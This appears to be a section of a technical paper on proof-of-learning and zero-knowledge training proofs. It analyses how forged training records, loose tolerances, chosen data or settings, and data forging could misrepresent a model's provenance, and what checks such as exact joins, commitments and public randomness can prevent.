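A forger only needs to fake one stage, so a forged ten-stage chain may have to pass only one check that it should fail. The product rule therefore gives less protection against forgery than it may seem to. Suppose a forged stage passes 30% of the time and the other nine stages are honest, each passing 95% of the time. The chain then passes with probability 0.3 × 0.95⁹, or about 19%. If the forger uses the infinitesimal update attack, which practically always passes under a fixed tolerance, that probability rises to 63%. The verifier would accept this chain slightly more often than a completely honest one.

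The forger can also choose the stage with the loosest check. A thief might forge a PoL record that ends at a stolen base model, fine-tune the model for a few hundred steps, and attach a cryptographic proof of the fine-tuning. That proof would be correct, but the fine-tuning would have started from weights with a false history. Once the verifier adds the forged record to the list, every later model built on those weights inherits the false history without another check.

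### Why joins should be exact

A chain can also go wrong between stages, even if every stage is correct. Suppose that a verifier compares the last weights of one stage with the first weights of the next, and lets them differ by up to δ. With δ = 0.008 d_ref, the value that Fang and colleagues used in their experiments, 125 joins can hide a total change of

125 × 0.008 d_ref = d_ref

which is the distance between two independently trained models.

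Accidental differences would mostly cancel out. If 125 differences of this size pointed in random directions, they would typically add up to √125 × 0.008 d_ref, or about 0.09 d_ref. But a forger can make them all point towards the stolen weights. The stages between the joins can be single training steps at a tiny learning rate, each with an exact proof. This moves the infinitesimal update attack from the training steps to the joins.

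The join between two stages doesn't need an error tolerance. The verifier needs one when repeating training because recalculating the weights introduces noise, but a join involves no calculation. The trainer saves the weights to a file at the end of one stage and loads the same file to begin the next, so the verifier can hash both copies and require identical hashes, even if the two stages ran on different hardware.

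The published PoL procedure leaves this comparison implicit. Its pseudocode checks the earlier record without referring to the new record's initial weights, so implementers must make sure that the two match.

Ordinary hashing doesn't work for weights that the verifier has recomputed. Jia and colleagues considered saving a chain of hashes instead of full checkpoints, which would take far less space. But changing a single bit changes the whole hash, so the verifier's slightly different weights would never match an honest prover's, and the verifier couldn't tell from the hashes how far apart the two were. They also mention locality-sensitive hashing, which usually gives similar inputs the same result, but they left to future work the problem of finding a distance limit that suits every choice of E, Q and k. Using it at a join would bring back the tolerance that an ordinary hash avoids.

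Two stages join exactly only if nobody changes the checkpoint between them. The hashes will differ if one stage ends with 32-bit weights and the next starts from a 16-bit copy, or if someone merges LoRA matrices into the main weights between stages. The prover should record each conversion as its own stage, with a fixed rule that the verifier can check exactly.

### Adding up soundness errors

With exact joins, the main remaining risk in a cryptographic chain is that the verifier accepts a false stage proof. Let εⱼ be the chance of this at stage j, and let ε be the largest of these chances. If a false chain passes, at least one of its stages must be false and have passed. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

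P(false chain passes) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_R ≤ Rε

This is the union bound, and it holds whether or not the stages are independent. With 1,000 stages and ε = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the total is below 2⁻⁹⁰, or less than one in 10²⁷, because 1,000 is less than 2¹⁰. Even if each of the 78,000 steps in the running example had its own proof, the total would be below 2⁻⁸³.

An attacker can come close to the bound by attempting a false proof of the first stage and, if it fails, completing that stage honestly and trying the next. With ten stages and ε = 0.05, this strategy would succeed about 40% of the time, compared with a bound of 50%. Chaining is therefore safe only if ε is tiny. If the verifier demands proofs for a random 10% of the steps in each stage, a single false step escapes detection 90% of the time. The bound for ten such stages is 9, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

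Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose that the trainer of a very large model commit to values from every training step in a chain of hashes. After signing the end of the chain, an auditor picks random steps, and the trainer proves that the new weights in each of them follow from the old weights and the gradient. The paper describes the result as a directed chain from the first weights to the last, but the trainer proves only the links that the auditor picks.

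Within a chosen step, the auditor also samples entries from the result of each large matrix multiplication. With 4,605 sampled entries, the auditor misses an error that affects at least 1% of the entries about once in 10²⁰ attempts. But the auditor would miss a single false entry about 99.99% of the time in one of the example's matrices, which has 2,048 × 16,384 entries, or about 34 million. A union bound based on 10⁻²⁰ therefore covers only errors that reach the 1% threshold. The design would add an estimated 2% to 10% to the cost of training, far less than existing training proofs add, but nobody has built it yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and expect a working prototype to take about three years.

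### What the commitments have to cover

The verifier in a cryptographic chain usually can't see the weights, so it compares the final commitment of one stage with the initial commitment of the next. This works only if the commitments are binding. Otherwise, an attacker could end stage 1 with one set of weights, start stage 2 with another, and use the same commitment for both. If β is the chance that an attacker manages this at any join, the full bound is

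Rε + β

The next stage should reuse the earlier commitment to the weights. A hiding commitment includes a random number, so committing to the same weights again gives a different value, and the prover would need an extra proof that both commitments contain the same weights.

Matching weights are not enough if the optimiser stores other values between steps. Gradient descent with momentum, for example, keeps a running total v of past gradients:

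vₜ = μvₜ₋₁ + ∇L(Wₜ₋₁)

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − ηvₜ

Here μ controls how slowly old gradients fade and is often 0.9. Suppose that the stage proof covers these equations but lets the prover choose the initial value v₀ freely. A forger who wants to reach stolen weights W* can set

v₀ = ((W₀ − W*)/η − ∇L(W₀))/μ

Substituting this v₀ into the equations gives W₁ = W*, so the forger reaches the stolen model in one correctly proved step. For a ResNet-20 that starts 71.4 away from the stolen weights, with η = 0.1, v₀ would have a length of about 800, or roughly 1.5 per weight. Values of that size fit easily into the number formats that training proofs use. Rounding doesn't prevent the jump, because several values of v₀ round to the same change in the weights.

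The commitment at each join should therefore cover the optimiser's stored values as well as the weights. The Adam optimiser stores two extra numbers for each weight, so this commitment covers three times as many numbers as one to the weights alone. Alternatively, a public rule can reset the stored values to zero at the start of a stage, as is common when a different developer takes over.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also require a trainer resuming from a checkpoint to commit to the random seeds and the position in the dataset. If the trainer could choose the position freely, it could pause a run, train on favourable batches twice, skip others, and still produce a valid proof of every step.

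### Separate proofs or one recursive proof

A verifier can check the stage proofs one by one and compare the commitments at each join. Or the developers can link the stages by recursion, as some systems do for training steps, so that the verifier checks only the last proof.

Valiant (2008) introduced this kind of recursion in *Incrementally Verifiable Computation or Proofs of Knowledge Imply Time/Space Efficiency*. He wanted a prover whose memory use depends on the computation's memory use, not its running time. *Proof-Carrying Data and Hearsay Arguments from Signature Cards* (Chiesa and Tromer, 2010) extended the approach to computations that pass between parties who don't trust one another. Each party receives data with a proof attached, does its own part, and passes on the result with a new proof. This suits a model that several companies train in turn. The steps can form a branching graph,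 so the approach could also cover a model made by merging two others.

Recursion is much more useful within a stage than between stages, judging by recent figures from *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025). *SUMMER* proves the training of recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. For a network with 12 million weights, proving takes 70.1 seconds per training step. The final proof is 165 kilobytes however long the run is, and verifying it takes 20 milliseconds. If 1,000 stages each had such a proof, checking them separately would mean downloading 165 megabytes and spending 20 seconds on verification, which is a small burden. If each of 78,000 steps had a separate proof of the same size, the total would be about 13 gigabytes and 26 minutes.

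Separate stage proofs also make faults easier to find and repair. If researchers discover a missing constraint in the system that proved stage 2, the developer can prove stage 2 again and keep the other proofs. In a recursive chain, every later proof depends on the faulty one, so the developer has to remake those too. However, separate proofs reveal the number of stages and the commitments between them, which a company might want to keep private.

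### How deep recursion can go

Separate proofs also have a simpler security argument. Cryptographers show that a prover knows the witness, the secret values behind a proof, by describing an extractor, a procedure that recovers the witness from any prover who convinces the verifier. With separate proofs, one extractor for each stage is enough. If the extractors for two neighbouring stages recovered different weights for the same commitment, the attacker would have broken the commitment's binding property, and β accounts for this possibility.

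In a recursive chain, the extractor for the last proof recovers the proof before it. A second extractor then treats the first one as its prover, and so on down the chain. *Security Bounds for Proof-Carrying Data from Straightline Extractors* (Chiesa, Guan and colleagues, 2023) explains that this ruins most security arguments. If the extractor for a prover of size n can have size nᶜ, then after d levels of recursion the extractor can have size n to the power cᵈ. For c = 2 and a prover of size one million, five levels give an extractor of size 10¹⁹². Combining 78,000 step proofs in pairs takes 17 levels, while a sequential chain takes 78,000.

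These numbers describe a failure of the security argument, not an attack. Developers usually assume that a recursive chain is about as secure as one of its proofs, and Chiesa and colleagues prove this for systems with a straightline extractor. Such an extractor recovers the witness from the prover's queries to an idealised hash function and the answers, without rerunning the prover. If a single proof has error κ, earlier analyses of these systems gave an error of at most Nκ for N recursive checks, much like the union bound. The new bound is κ for a chain of any length.

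The theorem requires a proof system that can prove statements about its own idealised hash function, and the hash-based systems in common use can't do this. Chiesa and colleagues analyse a simplified version of those systems, with longer proofs, and conjecture that attacks on the real systems work no better. Their result is a reasonable guide for choosing security settings, but it doesn't prove that a particular recursive training proof is sound.

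Campanelli, Fiore and Pancholi (2025), in *When Can We Incrementally Prove Computations of Arbitrary Depth?*, note that nobody knows whether most existing schemes become insecure at greater depth or whether the available arguments are too weak. They also show how to build a deeper scheme from a shallower one already known to be secure. The method can extend a scheme from constant depth to a depth that grows with the size of the problem, with only logarithmic overhead.

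A developer can also limit the depth by dividing the run. With one recursive proof for every 1,000 steps, a 78,000-step run has 78 proofs, each with ten levels if the prover combines steps in pairs. At Li and Fan's proof size, the verifier would download about 13 megabytes and check all 78 proofs in less than two seconds.

### Inserting, dropping and swapping a stage

Suppose a company trains a model in three stages. Stage 1 trains a base model, stage 2 continues on medical text, and stage 3 fine-tunes the model to answer questions. Let c₀ be the commitment to the initial weights and optimiser state, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ the commitments at the end of each stage. The proofs cover c₀ → c₁, c₁ → c₂ and c₂ → c₃. The table shows what happens if an attacker rearranges the proofs. In it, the commitment x belongs to an extra stage, and d₁ and d₂ belong to another company's model.

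| Attempt | Proofs that the verifier receives | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Drop stage 2 | c₀ → c₁, c₂ → c₃ | c₁ and c₂ |
| Insert a stage after stage 1 | c₀ → c₁, c₁ → x, c₁ → c₂, c₂ → c₃ | x and c₁ |
| Swap stages 2 and 3 | c₀ → c₁, c₂ → c₃, c₁ → c₂ | c₁ and c₂, then c₃ and c₁ |
| Replace stage 2 with another model's stage | c₀ → c₁, d₁ → d₂, c₂ → c₃ | c₁ and d₁, then d₂ and c₂ |

The attacker could repair each mismatch by rerunning the later stages, but this would produce a different final model with its own correct record. To keep the same model and hide the medical text, the attacker would need other data that lead from c₁ to exactly c₂. No known method produces such a valid forgery with less computation than training.

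If the company drops the last stage, there is no mismatch, because the proofs for stages 1 and 2 form a correct chain for the model at c₂. To detect the omission, the verifier has to compare the last commitment with the model the company actually uses.

Exact joins also matter because an attacker could otherwise leave out a short fine-tuning stage. For a ResNet-20, a tolerance of 0.008 d_ref is about 0.57. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and a gradient length of 8, each step moves the weights by 0.0008, so a verifier with that tolerance could miss a stage of about 700 steps, which might be enough training to plant a backdoor.

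A recursive proof checks the same joins internally, but the verifier may see only c₀ and c₃. If the rule allows any number of approved stages, a developer can add an extra one, run the later stages again, and present a proof that looks the same from outside. To prevent this, each stage can add an entry to a running hash:

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁ ∘ cⱼ₋₁ ∘ cⱼ ∘ data commitment ∘ settings)

The recursive proof shows that h₃ is correct, and the verifier compares it with the value for the stages the company declared. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use a similar running value to add up the computation in a training run, and each new proof must show that the total is still below a limit announced in advance.

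An attacker can insert a stage without causing a mismatch if the stage leaves the weights unchanged. With a learning rate of zero, or one so small that every update rounds to zero, a stage can run from c₁ back to c₁ on any dataset, provided the optimiser's stored values also stay the same or return to zero. Every equation still holds, but the record lists data that had no effect on the model. A verifier can rule out most such stages by setting a minimum learning rate or by requiring the company to publish its list of stages before training begins.

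## What can a chain of sound proofs still misrepresent?

If every stage proof is sound, every join is exact and no equation is missing, the verifier knows that the final weights follow from the committed starting weights, data and settings. A dishonest prover can still choose those inputs to mislead the verifier. Verifiers can add rules about where the inputs come from, but each rule leaves gaps.

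### Starting from someone else's model

A thief can declare stolen weights W* to be a base model, commit to them as W₀, and prove a stage with a learning rate of zero, which leaves them unchanged. The thief then has a valid proof that W* results from "training" on whatever data the record lists.

A minimum learning rate doesn't solve this. The thief could fine-tune the model for a few ordinary steps and get a slightly different model with an equally true proof. The thief can even keep the weights unchanged at a permitted learning rate by using images that the model already classifies confidently. If the gradients were as small as those in Attack II, nearly every update would round to zero at a learning rate of 0.001 and a scale of 2¹⁶.

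The chain therefore has to begin with untrained weights. The verifier can require a proof that the first stage derived W₀ from a random seed. But proving the full training of a large language model is far beyond current systems, so most chains will have to start from a model that has already been trained.

For those chains, the verifier could keep a list of recognised base models and require the first commitment to match one of them. Someone then has to decide which models belong on the list. If anyone can add one, a thief can register a stolen model. Searching the list for duplicate commitments wouldn't reveal the theft if the thief had reordered the model's internal units, because the reordered model computes the same function but has a different commitment.

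A chain that starts from a recognised base model also leaves that model's own training unproved. A developer may prove that fine-tuning used only licensed text, but the base model could have learned from pirated books. The proof covers only the data used since the base model, and a verifier should say so.

A thief can satisfy even the strictest rule about starting weights by training a new model from a random start on the stolen model's answers. The new model has different weights but behaves much like the stolen one, and every proof in its chain is true. Because the stolen model's answers are used as training labels, the verifier would need evidence of who supplied the labels. A supplier could sign them, but the verifier would still have to trust the supplier.

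### Choosing data that lead to a chosen model

The exact relation also lets the prover choose the training data. A model with a single weight w shows how much freedom this can give. If the model predicts wx for an input x and the right answer is y, the loss ½(wx − y)² has gradient x(wx − y) with respect to w.

Suppose that w = 0, the stolen weight is 3 and the learning rate is 0.1. The forger lists one training example, with x = 1 and y = 30:

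gradient = 1 × (0 × 1 − 30) = −30

new w = 0 − 0.1 × (−30) = 3

The forger can reach the stolen weights in one exact step. This illustration, which is not an attack on a real network, also works for a linear model with many weights and one output. The forger sets the input x to the stolen weights minus the current ones, and the answer y to w · x + 1/η, where w is the current weights and η is the learning rate. The gradient is then −x/η, so the step adds exactly x to the weights.

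Limits on the data slow the forgery. If inputs and answers must lie between −1 and 1, the first step can move w by at most 0.1. A forger who picks the best example each time can still bring w to 3 in about 180 steps.

The verifier could also demand a commitment to the data before anyone knows the starting weight or the order of the examples. The answer y = 30 would then give the stolen weight only if w happened to start at 0. But the forger can label the data with the stolen model, which gives y = 3 for x = 1. Each step then closes 10% of the remaining gap to the stolen weight, whatever the starting weight. From w = 0, the model comes within 0.0001 of the stolen one after 98 steps. If a model's loss has a single lowest point, ordinary training on such data produces a near copy with a valid record.

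All such attempts on deep networks have failed so far, including Attack I and Fang and colleagues' searches for valid paths. The forger can't solve for the data directly, because each pixel affects hundreds of thousands of weights through many non-linear layers. Fang and colleagues compare recovering another model's exact weights to transferring its knowledge without any loss, whereas most existing transfer methods preserve only the model's behaviour on its task.

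### Stages that train only a few weights

Those failures are weaker evidence about stages that leave most of the network unchanged. Developers sometimes train only the last layer of an existing model. In a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, this layer turns 64 features into ten class scores, using 640 weights and ten biases. Since the features stay fixed, this amounts to training a linear model on them.

Suppose the stage uses the squared loss from the example above and accepts any number as a right answer. For each of the ten scores, the forger has 65 values to set and 128 adjustable answers, one for each image in the batch. If the images' features are varied enough, the forger can reach any chosen last layer in one step by solving ten small systems of linear equations, even with real, unaltered photographs. Rounding is unlikely to prevent this, because the learning rate shrinks each answer's rounding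 error before it reaches the weights.

A rule that permits only one-hot labels, which have a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class, would block this construction because the forger could no longer set the labels to arbitrary values. The proof can enforce this rule with a few extra equations, but the rule would also exclude honest methods that use probabilities as labels.

LoRA is an intermediate case. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, rank-8 LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. At 16 bits each, those 65,536 numbers take up about 1 million bits. A batch of 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, from a vocabulary of 32,000, contains almost 2 million bits. For a model with 64 such matrices, about 34 batches would in principle contain enough bits to specify all the trained numbers.

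This count doesn't show how to find suitable text, and text is harder to adjust than numerical labels. But the failed searches on ResNets involved training every weight, so a forger might still be able to reach a stolen pair of LoRA matrices. Someone who stole a company's fine-tuned version of a public model would have a recognised base and would only need to account for those small matrices.

### Settings that can do the work of training

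The settings can also carry information about the stolen weights. Some training software allows different learning rates for different parts of a model. If the rule allowed a separate rate for every weight, the forger could choose

ηᵢ = (wᵢ − wᵢ*) / gᵢ

where wᵢ is a current weight, wᵢ* the stolen one and gᵢ the gradient for that weight. Wherever the gradient isn't zero, a single step would reach the stolen value on any data. The prover should therefore have far fewer free settings than the model has weights, and a public formula should determine how they change during training.

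Limits on individual settings may not be enough, because settings interact. Many optimisers use weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero:

new W = (1 − ηλ)W − η∇L(W)

The strength of the pull, λ, is often around 0.0001. With η = 0.1 and λ = 10, the first term is zero, so the old weights affect the result only through the gradient. Most of the benefit of a proved random start is then lost after one step.

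The verifier can also cap how far the weights move. Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a limit c, so a plain step moves the weights by at most ηc. Covering a distance D then takes at least

D / (ηc)

steps. For a ResNet-20 that starts 71.4 from the stolen weights, with η = 0.1 and c = 1, the minimum is 714 steps. This rules out a one-step jump, but 714 steps are still less than 1% of honest training. A stricter cap would force a forger to take more steps but could also slow honest training.

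A list of approved training methods would be easier to check than general limits, but it would need frequent updates because researchers keep changing their optimisers and learning-rate schedules. A developer with an unusual but honest method would have to wait for approval or train without a proof.

### Data forging and the true source of an update

A prover may also misstate which data produced real checkpoints. One way is data forging, which means replacing batches in a real record. The idea comes from research on machine unlearning, the removal of an example's influence from a trained model, for instance after a person asks a company to delete their data.

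Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, considered an owner who pretends to have retrained a model without a certain example. A model thief has only the final weights, but this owner has the complete training log and needs to change only the steps that used the example. For each of those steps, the owner:

1. Draws a pool of other examples from the training set.
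2. Forms M random batches from the pool.
3. Calculates the update from each batch and keeps the one that ends closest to the recorded next checkpoint.

If the example appeared once per epoch, forging takes M gradient calculations per epoch. This is fewer than retraining takes as long as M is smaller than the number of steps in an epoch, which is 390 in the running example.

Thudi and colleagues tested the method on LeNet5, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. The forged updates differed from the recorded ones by less than 10⁻⁴, and by about 10⁻⁶ with batches of 1,000 images.

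Large batches make forging easier because their averages are similar. Let σ² be the total variance of the update from a single random example. The average over b examples has variance σ²/b, so by Chebyshev's inequality a batch's update is at least ε from the mean with a probability of at most

σ² / (bε²)

Two batches that both land within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other. For any positive ε, the probability that a batch lands farther than ε from the mean falls to zero as the batch size b grows. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a training log can't prove that the trainer never used a particular example, and they recommend verifiable computation instead.

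The theorem guarantees very little at realistic batch sizes. With σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, a 99% guarantee over 78,000 steps would require batches of about 78 billion examples. Forging may work with far smaller batches, but the evidence for that is experimental.

### Forging errors compared with hardware noise

The experiments left open whether a verifier would notice the forged updates. Suliman and colleagues measured how much honest updates differ when someone recalculates them. The table shows the largest differences for a LeNet trained on handwritten digits. Float16 and bfloat16 are both 16-bit formats, but bfloat16 keeps fewer significant digits.

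| Arithmetic | Hardware for the repeat | Largest honest error |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | Same type of GPU | 10⁻⁸ |
| 32-bit | Different type of GPU | 10⁻⁷ |
| 32-bit, deterministic mode | Same type of GPU | 0 |
| 32-bit, deterministic mode | Different type of GPU | 10⁻⁶ |
| Mixed precision with float16 | Not stated | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Mixed precision with bfloat16 | Not stated | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |

When the forger replaced a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times larger than the noise in 32-bit and float16 training, and about 100 times larger than the noise in bfloat16 training. These errors are hard to reconcile with Thudi and colleagues' reported error of 10⁻⁶ for large batches, which is no larger than some of the noise in the table.

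Replacing a single example worked better but less reliably, with errors ranging from close to the noise to almost 100,000 times larger. The error was smallest for examples with a low loss, since these barely affect the update. But an owner who wants to deny using an example has to forge every step that used it, including early steps, when the model hadn't yet learned the example and its gradient was large.

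Detecting the known attacks depends on setting the right tolerance, which is hard. Suliman and colleagues describe a verifier who measures noise of 10⁻⁸ on one GPU and sets the tolerance at that level. An honest record from another GPU could have an error of 10⁻⁶ and fail. If the verifier raises the tolerance to 10⁻⁶, a forgery with ten times the original noise will pass.

### What exact arithmetic changes

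Baluta and colleagues argued for accepting no error. Their paper *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other set of data samples could have produced a checkpoint. A verifier can test these conditions efficiently on a real checkpoint, and every checkpoint sampled in the experiments met them. In a talk with the same title, Baluta proposed using the test in court to settle disputes over copyrighted training data.

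One such condition could be that the examples' gradients are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Two different batches from the dataset then can't have the same average gradient. A ResNet-20 has more than five times as many weights as CIFAR-10 has training images, so the gradients have enough dimensions for all of them to be independent.

According to Suliman and colleagues, the analysis by Baluta and colleagues covers only replacements from the existing dataset. A forger might find suitable examples elsewhere. Suliman and colleagues proved that this is impossible for a fully connected network with batches of one example and one-hot labels, because two different examples never give the same gradient. With larger batches, the examples' changes can cancel out. Let d be the number of inputs, b the batch size and d₁ the number of units in the first layer.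 A batch has infinitely many exact replacements if

db > d₁(d + b)

The left side counts the input values the forger can change, and the right side counts the equations that keep the first layer's outputs and gradient the same. With 32 images of 784 pixels each and 8 units in the first layer, there are 25,088 values and 6,528 equations. With 100 units there would be 81,600 equations, and the count would no longer guarantee a solution. The replacement pixels are also arbitrary real numbers, so a proof that checks for whole numbers from 0 to 255 would reject almost all the replacements.

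*zkUnlearner* (2025), a framework for zero-knowledge proofs of unlearning, distinguishes exact forgery, which has no error, from approximate forgery, which has a small error. An exact training proof rejects approximate forgeries on any hardware. Thudi and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't apply to such a proof, since it assumes that the verifier must accept some error because of floating-point arithmetic.

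Exact forgery is still possible in some cases, most simply when the training data contains duplicates. If two publishers supplied the same article, a developer can replace one copy with the other and get exactly the same update. Thudi and colleagues use this case to ask whether the developer needs to change the model at all when one publisher withdraws.

Rounding also makes some forged updates match the real ones. At a scale of 2¹⁶, a forged update with a total error of 10⁻⁴ would change roughly 1,300 of LeNet5's 61,706 rounded weights, and one with an error of 10⁻⁶ would change about 13. An exact proof would reject both. Fewer weights would differ with a coarser scale or a lower learning rate, and if every update rounds to zero, any batch would match.

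Some exact matches must exist even among legal images, where different batches lead to identical weights, because there are more possible batches than possible new models. A batch of 1,000 handwritten digits has about 6.3 million bits of pixel data, while LeNet5's weights, at 32 bits each, have about 2 million bits in total. This counting argument doesn't guarantee a match for a particular batch, and most legal batches look like random noise. The security of exact proofs against data forging therefore depends on Suliman and colleagues' unproved conjecture that such matches are infeasible to find.

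*The Measure of Deception* (2025) bounds the volume of data that could serve as a replacement, both for forgers who replace only the copies of one example and for forgers who replace the whole batch. A small volume means random data would rarely work, but a forger can search deliberately. The analysis of batch training also assumes a smooth loss function, which a standard ReLU network doesn't have.

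The batch size also needs a rule. The forgery definition in *zkUnlearner* allows the replacement batch to have a different number of examples, which gives the forger more options. A public rule can fix the size, and committing to the data before training can stop the forger from changing examples afterward.

### True statements about the wrong data

A prover can also mislead people about the data without forging anything. Suppose a company commits to a million licensed documents and proves 1,000 training steps with batches of 128. The run used at most 128,000 documents, or 12.8%, but the company can truthfully say that it trained the model on data from the licensed collection. The verifier can correct the impression that the run used the whole collection by publishing the number of steps and the share of the data used.

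Claims that a model never used certain data are harder to check. A developer could change one pixel in every copyrighted photograph, commit to the altered versions and train on them honestly. The developer could then correctly prove that the originals are absent from the dataset. But the model would be almost the same as one trained on the originals, because small changes in the data usually cause small changes in the updates.

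A search for close matches in the committed dataset could catch this, but someone has to define what counts as close. A loose definition would flag independent photographs of the same building, while a strict one would miss cropped or translated copies. If the dataset is secret, the developer also has to prove the search result in zero knowledge.

### Picking one history out of many

Requiring a developer to commit to a dataset before training does not stop them from first training in private, looking for replacement data that give the same updates, and then committing to the false dataset. The official run starts after the commitment and repeats the private one, so the timestamps are in the right order even though the developer knew the result in advance.

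Public randomness can make the private run useless. The developer would:

1. Publish commitments to the data, the settings and the number of steps.
2. Wait for a public source to release a random value that nobody could have predicted.
3. Hash that value with the commitments to get the seed for the initial weights and the batch order.
4. Train the model and prove that the run used this seed.

The official run now starts from different weights and follows a different path, so batches forged for the private run no longer match. The protection is weaker in fine-tuning, where the starting weights are already public and only the batch order and any new weights are random. It also can't help with models that developers have already trained.

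Control over the order of training examples would be useful to an attacker even if the data were clean. Thudi and colleagues describe a finding by Shumailov and colleagues that an attacker can slow or stop training just by reordering ordinary examples, and can even teach the model behaviour that the data don't contain. If the developer chose the seed that sets the order, a proof could truthfully show that every example was harmless even though their order taught the model such behaviour.

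Public randomness doesn't stop a developer from registering 100 runs and publishing only the best. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, the best of 100 will typically score about 0.5 points above the average. The proof of that run is valid, and so is a separate proof of its test score, but readers may think the method usually scores this high. A developer could also select for something less visible, such as how the model treats a competitor's products.

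To expose this selection, the verifier would need a public register of every run and an explanation for each abandoned one. Large runs also fail for ordinary reasons, such as hardware faults, so a missing result doesn't prove cheating. A developer could also register runs through several companies, or select in private by using small models to find the most favourable dataset before making any commitment.

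The same problem affects claims about total computation. A chain can prove how much computation went into the published model, but it leaves out failed attempts and preliminary experiments, so a limit on computation that counts only the published chain would miss them. To count them, an auditor would also have to monitor the developer's machines.

### What a correct proof leaves open about work and priority

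A chain can also overstate how much the model was trained. A prover can claim a million steps for a stage with a learning rate of zero, knowing the final weights before calculating a single gradient. Making the proof still takes substantial work, but the steps it proves may have taught the model nothing. The verifier could require a minimum change in the weights or the loss at each stage, but weights can move back and forth without improving, and honest training often levels off and could then fail the requirement.

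A forger can't easily save work by waiting for an unusually short honest run. Suppose again that the computation for honest training has a standard deviation of 10% of its average. A bound by Fang and colleagues implies that a forger would need at least 27 honest runs for a two-in-three chance of finding one that takes half the average computation. The search would take far more computation than it saved. The bound doesn't cover a forger who uses the stolen weights to find a shortcut.

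Even a proof of real, substantial training doesn't show who did it. Someone who steals the training log along with the weights can make a new proof. A zero-knowledge proof hides the log from its readers but can't protect the files on the owner's computer. A timestamp helps only if the owner published a commitment first.

The owner can tie the history more closely to a name by including it in the hash that produces the seed:

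seed = H(name ∘ data commitment ∘ settings ∘ public random value)

A thief who replaces the owner's name gets a different seed and different initial weights, so the stolen log no longer matches them. To claim the model, the thief would need a new valid training path from those weights to the same final weights. The owner has to include the name before training begins, and the name shows only who registered the run. If a company registers a run but a contractor does all the work, the proof will still show the company's name.
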